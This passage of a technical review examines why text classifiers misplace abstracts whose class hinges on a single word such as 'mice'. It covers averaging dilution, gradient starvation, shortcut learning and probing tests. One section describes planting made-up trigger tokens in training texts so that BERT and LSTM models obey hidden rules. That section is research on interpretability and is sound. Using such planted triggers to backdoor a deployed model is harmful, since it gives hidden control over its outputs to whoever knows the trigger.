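Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For ten sentences with a C_pair of 0.5, C_mean is 0.26. With a hundred sentences it would rise only to 0.29, so in longer texts C_mean depends mainly on how much the sentences differ. The paper also finds this relationship in transformer models that encode ten joined sentences together, without explicitly averaging sentence vectors.

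The average distance can hide the loss of a single sentence. Suppose nine sentences of an abstract have the same vector, and the vector of the tenth, the only one that mentions mice, is at right angles to theirs. C_pair is then 0.2 and C_mean is only 0.09, although the pooled vector is 0.89 from the tenth sentence and 0.01 from the other nine.

*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) describes the same problem in document search. A long document can contain the answer to a query and still rank low, because its single vector mostly represents the rest of the text. According to the paper, current models can read 4,000 to 32,000 tokens at once, so the model receives the relevant passage, but the output vector underrepresents that passage. The problem should be milder for an abstract of 265 words.

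Technical terms may suffer more than ordinary words. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) mentions in its background section that embedding models struggle with jargon and other terms rare in their training data, and that BM25, a ranking formula based on exact word matches, outperforms many of them on specialised collections. This is only indirect evidence, because a model can rank documents badly for many reasons.

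None of these studies changes one technical term in a long passage and checks whether the vector still reflects it. The French experiment by Touchent and de la Clergerie comes closest, but they inserted a whole fact and tested the summary vector instead of an average. It is therefore still unclear how well current embedding models preserve a word like "mice" in an abstract.

### Why dilution cannot explain the gap between CBOW and skip-gram

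Dilution alone can't explain why the custom CBOW vectors did better than the custom skip-gram vectors on A1 and A2, because fastText averaged both. The abstracts had the same number of words and mentions of "mice" or "meta-analysis" in both cases, so L and R in the ratio Rs/(σ√L) were identical. Only the pushes of the words could differ, and these depend on the word vectors and how the classifier learned to use them.

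A modest difference in the pushes would have been enough. In the abstract with 250 words, "mice" fails to outweigh the other words with a push of +3 but narrowly outweighs them with +5.0. It also outweighs them at +3 if they each push by −0.01 instead of −0.02. CBOW may have given the decisive words a stronger push or the surrounding words a weaker one, and the published results don't show which. Because the comparison used ranks, CBOW may also have placed A1 and A2 better partly by changing the scores of other abstracts.

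Dilution also can't explain why A2 would be placed in T3/T4 rather than T1/T2, though it can make "mice" too weak to put A2 in T0. The choice between those other classes depends on what the classifier had learned about the other words in the abstract.

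## Why training settles on other cues

The dilution arithmetic starts from a fixed push for each word, but training determines how strong that push is. A classifier that could have learned a strong push for "mice" may still learn a weak one. The word may occur in too few labelled abstracts. Other vocabulary, such as the names of genes and cells, may already predict the class, which leaves little error to increase the weight for "mice". Or the other cues may be easier to extract from the representation. More labelled abstracts help if the word is rare. If other vocabulary already predicts the class, they help little unless they include abstracts where that vocabulary predicts the wrong class.

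### One hundred abstracts and two cues

Logistic regression learns through repeated small corrections. In the plainest version, with a step size of one, each step changes the weight of cue j by

Δwⱼ = average over all abstracts of (y − p) · xⱼ

Here y is 1 for a T0 abstract and 0 for any other, p is the classifier's current probability of T0, and xⱼ is the value of the cue in that abstract. An abstract contributes nothing if it lacks the word, because xⱼ is zero, and almost nothing if the classifier already classifies it confidently and correctly, because y − p is close to zero.

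In an invented set of 100 abstracts, half are T0. The word "mice" occurs in ten abstracts, all of them T0. The rest of the vocabulary acts as a single cue, which is +1 if the abstract reads like laboratory work and −1 if it reads like clinical research. This cue matches the label in all 100 abstracts. The table shows the result of 100 training steps, starting from weights of zero and without a constant term. The last column gives the classifier's result for a new mouse study that reads like clinical research.

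| Cues the classifier can use | Weight of "mice" | Weight of the vocabulary | Probability of T0 for the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mice" alone, in 2 abstracts | 0.8 | – | 0.69 |
| "Mice" alone, in 10 abstracts | 2.2 | – | 0.90 |
| "Mice" in 10 abstracts, and the vocabulary | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.02 |

Rarity slows the learning of "mice", but the vocabulary slows it far more. Learning the vocabulary raises the probability of the right class on all 100 abstracts, including the ten with "mice", and so removes the error that training would have used to adjust the weight of "mice". By the hundredth step, the correction to that weight is about one seventieth of its initial size. The classifier makes no mistakes on the training data, so its results there don't reveal the problem.

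Now suppose that one of the ten mouse studies in the training data reads like clinical research. Its vocabulary suggests the wrong label, so the error on that abstract stays large and only "mice" can reduce it. After 100 steps "mice" has a weight of about 1.25, three times as much as before, but the vocabulary still has a larger weight, at 4.1. "Mice" takes nearly 600 steps to outweigh the vocabulary. A single counterexample is enough here if training continues long after the classifier has fitted the other 99 abstracts.

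### Starved gradients

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It analyses a network whose inputs always contain one feature and only sometimes contain another, and shows that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The definition applies to the network at the end of training, so training for longer does not necessarily restore that response. The paper proves that starvation occurs with two partly overlapping features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters.

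A small experiment illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane, separated by a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly allows a straight line to separate them too, though only by a narrow margin. After the shift, a network with 500 hidden units used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also notes that starvation can be useful, because the unlearned features may be ones that would have caused overfitting.

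### Predictivity and availability

The classifier learns to rely on the vocabulary in the worked example partly because that vocabulary occurs in every abstract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is the probability that it points to the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

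They generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core cue and a shortcut, and combined them into an input vector of 100 numbers. They made a cue more available by multiplying its part of the vector, which represents repeating or enlarging the cue, and less available by passing it through layers of a random network. After training, they measured how far a model's decisions followed each cue, on a scale from −1 (only the core cue) to +1 (only the shortcut). The shortcut bias is the model's score minus that of the statistically best classifier, which may itself use both cues.

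The core cue was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right no more often than that. Networks trained on 3,200 examples still preferred the shortcut once it was available enough. In the case that Hermann and colleagues illustrate, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, they derived a condition. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a · μ, where a is the scale of the cue in the input and μ rises with its predictivity:

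μ = Φ⁻¹(predictivity)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.90 gives a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 gives 1.04, so the classifier is more sensitive to the weaker cue if that cue's scale is more than 1.24 times the stronger cue's. For cues that are right 99% and 70% of the time, the threshold is 4.4 times. These thresholds show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the derivation relies on several approximations and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative.

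The researchers found the same preference in images. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both predicted the class, an image classifier relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a classifier rely more on the bird.

In an abstract, dozens of words reflect the style of a clinical report, while "mice" may occur only once, so the style is more available by this definition. But Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models have hardly any shortcut bias, and proved that a linear network has none. The fastText classifier of 2017 applies a linear function to an average, so their main result does not directly apply to it.

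A linear model avoids the bias by giving a faint cue a larger weight, which takes training. Suppose 26 words of an abstract have similar vectors that all point to one class. Together they change the average 26 times as much as a single word does. This factor applies both when the classifier corrects its weights and when it uses them, so one training step raises the group's contribution to the score 676 (26 × 26) times as much as the single word's. After a few passes through 430 abstracts, the single word may still contribute far less than the group.

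### How easily a model can extract a cue

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure how available a cue is in a pretrained language model before fine-tuning. The measure, called extractability, is based on description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the cue's values to someone who already has the texts.

The calculation takes the texts in blocks. A classifier learns to detect the cue from the first block and predicts it in the next, then trains on that block too, predicts the one after, and so on. Each text adds −log₂ q bits to the total, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. Suppose there are 100 texts and the first ten add one bit each. If the classifier for one cue gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 from then on, the other 90 texts add 6.7 bits, for a total of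 16.7. If the classifier for a second cue gives only 0.6 for the next 40 texts and 0.95 for the last 50, the total is 43.2. The second cue is harder to extract, even though both classifiers end up equally accurate.

They assume a target cue that always determines the label and a spurious cue that usually accompanies the target. Training examples that contain the spurious cue without the target are evidence against the spurious cue. They hypothesize that the harder the target is to extract, the larger the share of these examples the model needs before it adopts the target.

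They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using 200,000 training examples and a small recurrent network. The spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contained the spurious cue alone. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the description length rose from about 300 bits to nearly 400,000, and the network failed even when a large share of the examples contained the spurious cue alone.

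Detecting "mice" in any role resembles the easy target, since a classifier only has to find one word. Classifiers also learn planted one-token rules almost perfectly, which fits with this. Telling whether the mice belong to this study or an earlier one is more like the hard target, because it depends on how several words relate. A model could therefore learn the keyword from few examples and still need many more to learn when to ignore it.

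Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of target and spurious cues and about 2,000 sentences per pair. The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious cue, the less evidence the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a version of BERT pretrained on more text), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. It was −0.58 for a recurrent network on fixed GloVe word vectors, but that network reliably learned the target for only 11 of the 20 pairs, even without a competing cue. The researchers note that these correlations do not show that changing a cue's extractability changes its use.

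In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt contained a target cue and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious cue was the word "review".

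For the target easiest to extract, the model earned high rewards without any counterexamples. Targets that were harder to extract required counterexamples in 1%, 5% and finally 50% of the training prompts. At 50%, the model did well on the counterexamples, but its reward dropped sharply on prompts with both cues. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. They also discarded training runs that did badly on prompts with neither cue, so the results describe only runs that had learned at least that part of the task.

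### Few labels favour simple rules

Description length also offers an account of why a small training set leads to simple cues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as looking for the cheapest description of the labels. The total cost of a rule is

cost = bits to describe the rule + N · (average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained)

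where N is the number of labelled examples. The first part is the same for any N, so it dominates when labels are few. A more accurate but more complicated rule becomes worthwhile when

N > (extra bits to describe it) / (bits saved per label)

Suppose a rule that uses "mice" correctly takes 200 more bits to describe than one based on general vocabulary, but saves a quarter of a bit per abstract. The learner should switch to it at 800 abstracts, almost twice as many as a training set in the 2017 study had. If pretraining had already taught the model half of what the rule requires, the rule would take only 100 more bits and the learner should switch at 400 abstracts. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining helps, but their networks all started from random weights.

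They tested the theory on networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another version, a column of pixels contained one of many patterns that were highly predictive of the label but took many examples to learn. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to these patterns. Across both versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

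So with more labels, a model can replace a simple shortcut with a complicated one. The theory also assumes that a model uses one cue or the other, but the networks shifted gradually and used both for a while. This gradual shift is probably closer to what happens with an abstract, where dozens of words each carry some information.

### Which cue a language model picks from a prompt

A large language model can classify texts from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Several rules usually fit so few examples, and the one the model applies shows which kind of rule it is biased towards.

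In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples in which two cues predicted the label equally well. For instance, every positive review might contain the word "food" and every negative review might lack it. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two cues disagreed. Both the base model and a version trained to follow instructions used sentiment much more often than the presence of a word. On pairs of sentences, the base model tended to use surface cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned one tended to use meaning.

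A preference for meaning is usually desirable, but it is a problem when the user wants a keyword rule. The task closest to the "mice" case is one where the label could depend either on whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not" or on whether that sentence followed from the first. The table shows how often each model's label matched the negation cue when the two cues disagreed.

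| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ambiguous examples | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| With an instruction to use the negation | 48.0% | 63.4% |
| With half the examples changed so that only the negation fits | 54.6% | 35.4% |

For the instruction-tuned model, eight examples that contradicted its preferred rule barely changed the share, while an instruction nearly doubled it. The base model learned more from the examples. Instructions did not always help, even with the tuned model. When the intended cue was word overlap, they slightly reduced the use of that cue. GPT-3 is several generations old, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

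### Learning from a few counterexamples

The argument for pretraining is that it lets a model learn from examples too rare to affect one trained from scratch. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examined this with MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. In MNLI, a second sentence that only repeats words from the first usually does follow. The test set HANS contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The nurse beside the patient slept" does not imply "The patient slept". PAWS does the same for paraphrases, with pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. For PAWS, the researchers trained the models on QQP, a collection of question pairs.

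| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining, larger models and more pretraining text all improved accuracy on HANS but helped little on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to counterexamples in the training set, MNLI, which has 727 pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. As the researchers removed these and similar pairs, accuracy on HANS fell, to near chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore made the models much better at learning from a few hundred pairs not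 to rely on word overlap, but had not taught them this as a general rule.

QQP has 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, apparently too few for models to learn a pattern that is harder than the one in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on examples like those in each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS reached only around 90% with 11,990 training pairs.

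The counterexamples also took longer to learn, as in the worked example. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on the challenging pairs kept rising until about the tenth. Ending training when the ordinary score levels off may therefore be too early for the model to learn the rare cases well.

The 727 pairs are about 0.2% of MNLI. The same share of 430 abstracts is less than one abstract, so a small collection may well contain no mouse study that reads like clinical research. If it contains none, pretraining cannot help the model learn from such counterexamples.

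*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proposes another reason pretraining helps. A model that learns to fill in masked words can estimate a misleading word from its context, including the reliable words. A classifier that uses this estimate also relies indirectly on the reliable words. The paper assumes that the reliable words predict the label perfectly.

A model that relies on the wrong cue often still represents the right one. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in a collection where most waterbirds appeared over water. Its accuracy was 68.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. They then retrained only the last layer, using a smaller set of images in which bird and background were unrelated, and accuracy on the worst combination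 rose to 91.1%. A method designed to prevent reliance on the background reached 90.6% without this retraining, but it did not beat ordinary training once both had a retrained last layer. They found the same pattern with BERT on two text collections. In these cases, ordinary training had learned the right feature but given it too little weight.

Newer evidence suggests that transformers still favour easy cues when they learn from scratch. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and simpler fully connected networks on strings of bits. Each cue depended on whether a hidden half of its bits contained an odd number of ones, so longer cues were harder to learn. In one experiment, five easy cues were each right 60% of the time, so a majority vote of the five was right 68% of the time, while a sixth cue was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network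 failed to learn the perfect cue reliably when it was ten or more bits long, or 14 or more if the easy cues had only two bits each.

With unlimited new examples, the simpler networks improved, but the transformers often got worse. The transformers generally did better than the simpler networks with unreliable cues and worse with complicated ones. A wider transformer trained on 30 times as much data for twice as many steps could be less accurate on a single perfect cue, because the larger dataset slowed learning. The two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings, so the contrast is not purely one of architecture. Neither Paren nor Marty and colleagues tested a large pretrained model, so their results don't show whether today's largest models still have the preference.

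### What this could mean for the two misplaced articles

Any application to A1 and A2 is inference, because Major and colleagues did not track how their classifiers learned.

Rarity is a better explanation for A1. If a tenth of the T3/T4 abstracts were meta-analyses, each training set would have contained about a dozen. Any abstracts outside T3/T4 that contained the word "meta-analysis" would have lowered its score for that class. The vocabulary of clinical trials, meanwhile, was common and pointed to T1/T2.

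"Mice" was probably not rare, since each training set had about 225 T0 abstracts. Redundancy is a more plausible explanation for A2, because most mouse studies also mention genes, cells or proteins, and the classifiers ranked T0 abstracts very well overall. Gradient starvation also requires the classifiers to have become confident on typical abstracts. They may have, since most of them gave article D1 a probability below 0.01% for T1/T2, which requires fairly large weights. Correctly classifying a mouse study that used the vocabulary of population health would then have depended on "mice", a word the classifiers had not had to use during training.

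But redundancy can also affect models that don't use word vectors. Bayesian logistic regression learns from the same kind of error, and a Laplace prior, if it used one, would have made it more likely to drop words that repeated information from other words. It still did best on T0, but without its ranking of A2, the comparison cannot show how much redundancy mattered.

Rarity also cannot explain why CBOW did better than skip-gram on both articles, because all eight sets of vectors were used with the same labelled abstracts. If the difference was more than chance, the two words may have been easier to extract from the CBOW vectors.

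## Testing whether a classifier uses the word

Dilution, rarity and redundancy remain guesses about A1 and A2 until someone changes the decisive word and reruns the classifiers. A classifier that recognises mouse studies by words like "knockout" could score just as well on average while ignoring "mice", so a good average score does not show that it uses the word.

MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, show that a classifier's average score can hide a specific weakness. They fine-tuned two transformers to detect social media posts that report a harmful side effect of a drug, with F1 scores of 0.698 and 0.700. They then tested both on short sentences such as "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft", where only the order of events suggests that the drug was the cause. One model got 48% of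 these right and the other 25%. Only eight of 1,000 randomly sampled posts expressed such an order, so the ordinary test set hardly measures this ability.

### Four tests on one abstract

There are four direct ways to test a word: delete it, swap it for a word that points to another class, insert it where it should not matter, or write a short sentence in which it alone decides. For the first three, the usual measure is the change in the predicted probability of the class:

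Δp = p(class | changed text) − p(class | original text)

The table applies the tests to the invented mouse abstract and the bag-of-words classifier from the first section. In that classifier, "mice" has a weight of 5.0 and trial words such as "placebo" count against T0.

| Test | Text | Correct answer | Score z | Probability of T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original abstract | T0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
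| Deletion | "Mice" removed | Unclear | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Swap | "Mice" changed to "patients" | Not T0 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Insertion | The patient version plus "The drug was safe in mice" | Not T0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Short sentence | "We studied mice" | T0 | 4.5 | 0.99 |

Deleting "mice" lowers the probability of T0 by 0.79, so this classifier uses the word. It also classifies the swapped abstract and the short sentence correctly. But when a remark about earlier animal work is added to the abstract of a trial in patients, the classifier labels it T0. Only the insertion test reveals this error, because the other tests don't put the word in a different role.

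In a real abstract, every mention of "mice" has to be deleted, along with "mouse" and "murine", because any that remain may hide the effect. It also helps to delete some ordinary words for comparison.

When a classifier is very confident, the score z, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), is a safer measure of a word's effect than the probability p. In the averaging example with 250 words, the classifier with weights 500 times larger gave T0 a probability of 0.02. Deleting "mice" lowers this to 0.00005, a change of only 0.02, but the score falls from −4.0 to −10.0, a bigger drop than in the table. If A2 was a confident mistake of this kind, a deletion test that reported only probabilities would have missed the influence of "mice".

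### Texts unlike any in the training data

The swap works well in the invented abstract because patients can also have high blood pressure and receive a placebo. In many real mouse studies, it would produce sentences such as "Knockout patients were housed four to a cage". A coder could not sensibly assign a stage to that sentence, and the classifier's training data contained nothing like it. If the classifier still chooses T0, it may be ignoring the species or responding to "knockout" and "cage". Changing those words too would make the text natural again, but the test would no longer isolate the effect of a single word.

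Deleting a word causes a milder version of the same problem. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" when "is" is deleted. This should matter little for the fastText models of 2017, because a classifier that averages word vectors ignores grammar, but it may matter for a transformer.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use an extreme case to explain why masking a word can be a misleading test. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests a word by replacing it with the mask token. That token never appeared in this training, so the classifier's output depends largely on the random seed and the training settings. Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement causes any change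 in the output. They object that the size of the change partly reflects the seed and settings, when people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned about the word.

They compared five ways of removing words, using each to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of a text's tokens. They took a smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less foreign to the model. Replacing the tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them worked best. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower than with the best method when the tokens were deleted, and up to 10.5 points lower when their vectors were replaced with zeros.

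Averaging the output over plausible replacements from a language model was often more than ten points worse. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) had favoured that method because it identified important words better than substituting zeros or an unknown-word token did. The two studies used different measures, and replacing half a text with plausible words can add a lot of misleading content. Replacing one word carries less of that risk, so trying several natural replacements for "mice" still seems reasonable.

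As a fix, Hase and colleagues also propose training on copies of the texts with most of their tokens removed. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts and an average of 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. It helps when building a new classifier, but it cannot explain the decisions of an existing one, because retraining produces a different classifier.

The tests can also be applied to large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares deletion, plausible replacement and other methods on six models. It measures the change in the log-probability of a fixed response, which would be the label in a classification task.

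### Planting a word that decides the label

When a test finds no effect, it helps to know that it would have detected a real one. Bastings and colleagues provide a positive control for this, using classifiers that have been shown to rely on a particular token.

They planted their made-up tokens at random positions in copies of texts from three collections: single sentences from film reviews (20 tokens on average), full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. A glowing review with the token for "negative" became a negative example. The altered copies enlarged each training set by 20%, so one text in six followed a planted rule. For rules that involved two tokens, the researchers also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model had to learn to ignore either token on its own.

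BERT and the older network, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Models trained without the planted examples got 50% on the same texts, so only the planted tokens could have been used to find the answer. On ordinary test texts, training with the planted examples lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the three kinds of rule.

So one token among roughly 200 can control the output, even in a pretrained model. But the LSTM pools its outputs with attention and BERT uses a summary vector, so the result does not show that a fastText classifier, which takes a plain average, would have done as well.

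The planted tokens also had advantages that real rare words lack. Adding planted examples in the same proportion to the roughly 430 training abstracts of 2017 would mean 86 abstracts with a perfectly reliable cue, whereas a phrase like "umbrella review" might occur once or not at all. The researchers also chose the token at random, so the rest of a planted text did not help predict its label. The model therefore could not use other words to eliminate the training error before it learned the token, as it can use the vocabulary of laboratory work before it learns "mice". Bastings and colleagues did not vary the share of planted examples, so the experiment does not show how few would have been enough.

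### Highlighted words can mislead

The planted tokens were mainly meant to test highlighting methods, which colour each word in a text by its supposed importance to the decision. A planted token is known to be the most important word, so a good method should rank it first.

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of methods:

- The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a token's vector. It is itself a list of numbers, which researchers reduce to one score by taking either its length or its mean.
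- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real text.
- LIME hides many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

The table shows the share of texts in which each method ranked a single planted token first.

| Method | LSTM: sentences | LSTM: reviews | LSTM: comments | BERT: sentences | BERT: reviews | BERT: comments |
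|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients from zero vectors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| LIME with 3,000 variants | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For BERT, taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length turns an almost perfect method into a poor one. Integrated gradients, a popular method, was almost flawless on the LSTM but missed the planted token in most of BERT's short sentences. It did better when it started from mask tokens instead of zero vectors, but still ranked the planted token first in only 71% of those sentences.

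LIME was the only method that did well on both models, though it did worse on rules that required two tokens. On the comments, one such rule lowered its precision for BERT to 0.59. The scores come from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gaps here are large.

The classifier may still have used the word "mice" even if a highlighting tool leaves it uncoloured. Deleting the word is a more direct check, but it can produce a text unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same dilemma: gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which need not match the effect of removing a word, while removal gives the model unfamiliar input.

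### Searching for shortcuts and removing them

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, who knew which token to look for, Ravuru and Srivastava built a tool, UNMASK, that searches for shortcuts nobody has specified. A language model reads training texts without their labels and writes short programs that check for surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "no" or "never". It proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. UNMASK discarded faulty programs and duplicates, required each pattern to be associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and kept the ten that scored best.

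A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier using it, so UNMASK tests for use in two steps. It first looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict the associated label more often on these texts. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second model checks the result. A pattern counts as used if the rewriting lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

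Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points.

The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the test for both models. It combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, and raises the odds of contradiction tenfold. Ravuru and Srivastava take this failure as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in principle, but this is a weak example because the average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation words, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts. The pattern may well have an effect that the test was too small to confirm.

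On film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns made of words like "terrible" and "excellent" and confirmed none. The average change in probability was below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label measures. A negative review has to stay negative when it is rewritten, so "terrible" is presumably replaced by an equally negative word, and the prediction should not change even if BERT uses the word.

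Similarly, an edit that preserves the label might replace "mice" with "rodents", and a good classifier's output would barely change. UNMASK is therefore suited to finding words that influence the classifier when they shouldn't. Testing whether it uses a decisive word requires an edit that changes the correct label, such as replacing "mice" with "patients".

The rewrites seem adequate. A human reviewer judged that, of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, a rewrite often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on any one pattern's effect.

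### Short sentences in which one word decides

Writing test sentences from scratch avoids damaging an existing text. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), this approach became a general method named CheckList, modelled on software testing. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels, such as "We studied mice".
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as inserting a remark about earlier animal work. The model fails if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.
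- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, such as swapping "mice" for "patients".

Templates with gaps produce large numbers of test sentences. For example, "We gave the drug to [number] [animals]" would yield hundreds of sentences about mice, rats and zebrafish.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and three commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The table shows the percentage of sentences each got wrong.

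| What the sentence tests | Example | BERT | RoBERTa | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive adjective or verb | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8–15.0 |
| A negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 13.2 | 2.6 | 18.8–54.2 |
| A negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 | 90.4–100 |
| The author's view against other people's | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 38.8 | 30.0 | 45.4–68.0 |

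When a single word determined the answer, BERT and RoBERTa were almost never wrong. They failed much more often when the sentence contained a strong word whose role made it irrelevant, as in the last row, which is the closest counterpart to an abstract that mentions earlier work in mice. These failures can't be seen in the models' accuracy on ordinary test sentences containing a negation, which was 91.5% for BERT and 93.9% for RoBERTa. The models date from 2019 and 2020, so the percentages are out of date, but newer models still handle a word's meaning better than its role.

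The best evidence for this comes from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for detecting hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports how three language models performed on it. Some cases quote hate speech in order to object to it, so they contain hateful words but should not be labelled hateful. Llama-3 got 94% of these cases wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

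*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies HateCheck to four current large language models and draws 2,046 pairs of related cases from it. The edit that separates the two cases changes the correct label in 600 pairs and leaves it unchanged in the other 1,446. A test set for "mice" would need both kinds of pair, because a classifier that reacts to every edit would do well if tested only on pairs where the label changes.

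MacPhail and colleagues found a similar problem with sentences about welcome side effects, such as weight loss in someone who wanted to lose weight. Their models labelled 96% of these test cases harmful. The models therefore passed almost every test where "harmful" was the correct label and failed more than nine in ten of the others.

Other successors use language models to write the test cases. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers languages of Southeast Asia, has 13,579 cases from translated templates and 19,802 from a language model. The generated cases are more varied and about 50% longer, but some do not fit the test they were meant for. *AutoTestForge* (2025) aims to automate the process further and mentions an adaptation of CheckList for clinical models.

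Templates also have weaknesses. Filling the gaps can produce stilted sentences, and MacPhail and colleagues noticed that every template for one of their tests contained "problem", which a model could have used to answer correctly. In a test of "mice", the sentences about mice and those about patients should therefore be identical except for that word.

Test sentences can also be too short to test a classifier of abstracts. Those of MacPhail and colleagues were about as long as the posts their models had been trained on, but "We studied mice" is far shorter than an abstract of 265 words. Averaging hardly dilutes "mice" in so short a sentence, so a classifier can get the sentence right and still make the error on A2. Embedding the same sentence in neutral text of 25, 100 and 265 words would show at what length the prediction changes. The test sentences also have to stay out of the training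 data, because a classifier that has seen a template may pass the test by recognising it. MacPhail and colleagues, however, suggest training on some of them to correct the faults they reveal.

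## How present-day classifiers handle study type and species

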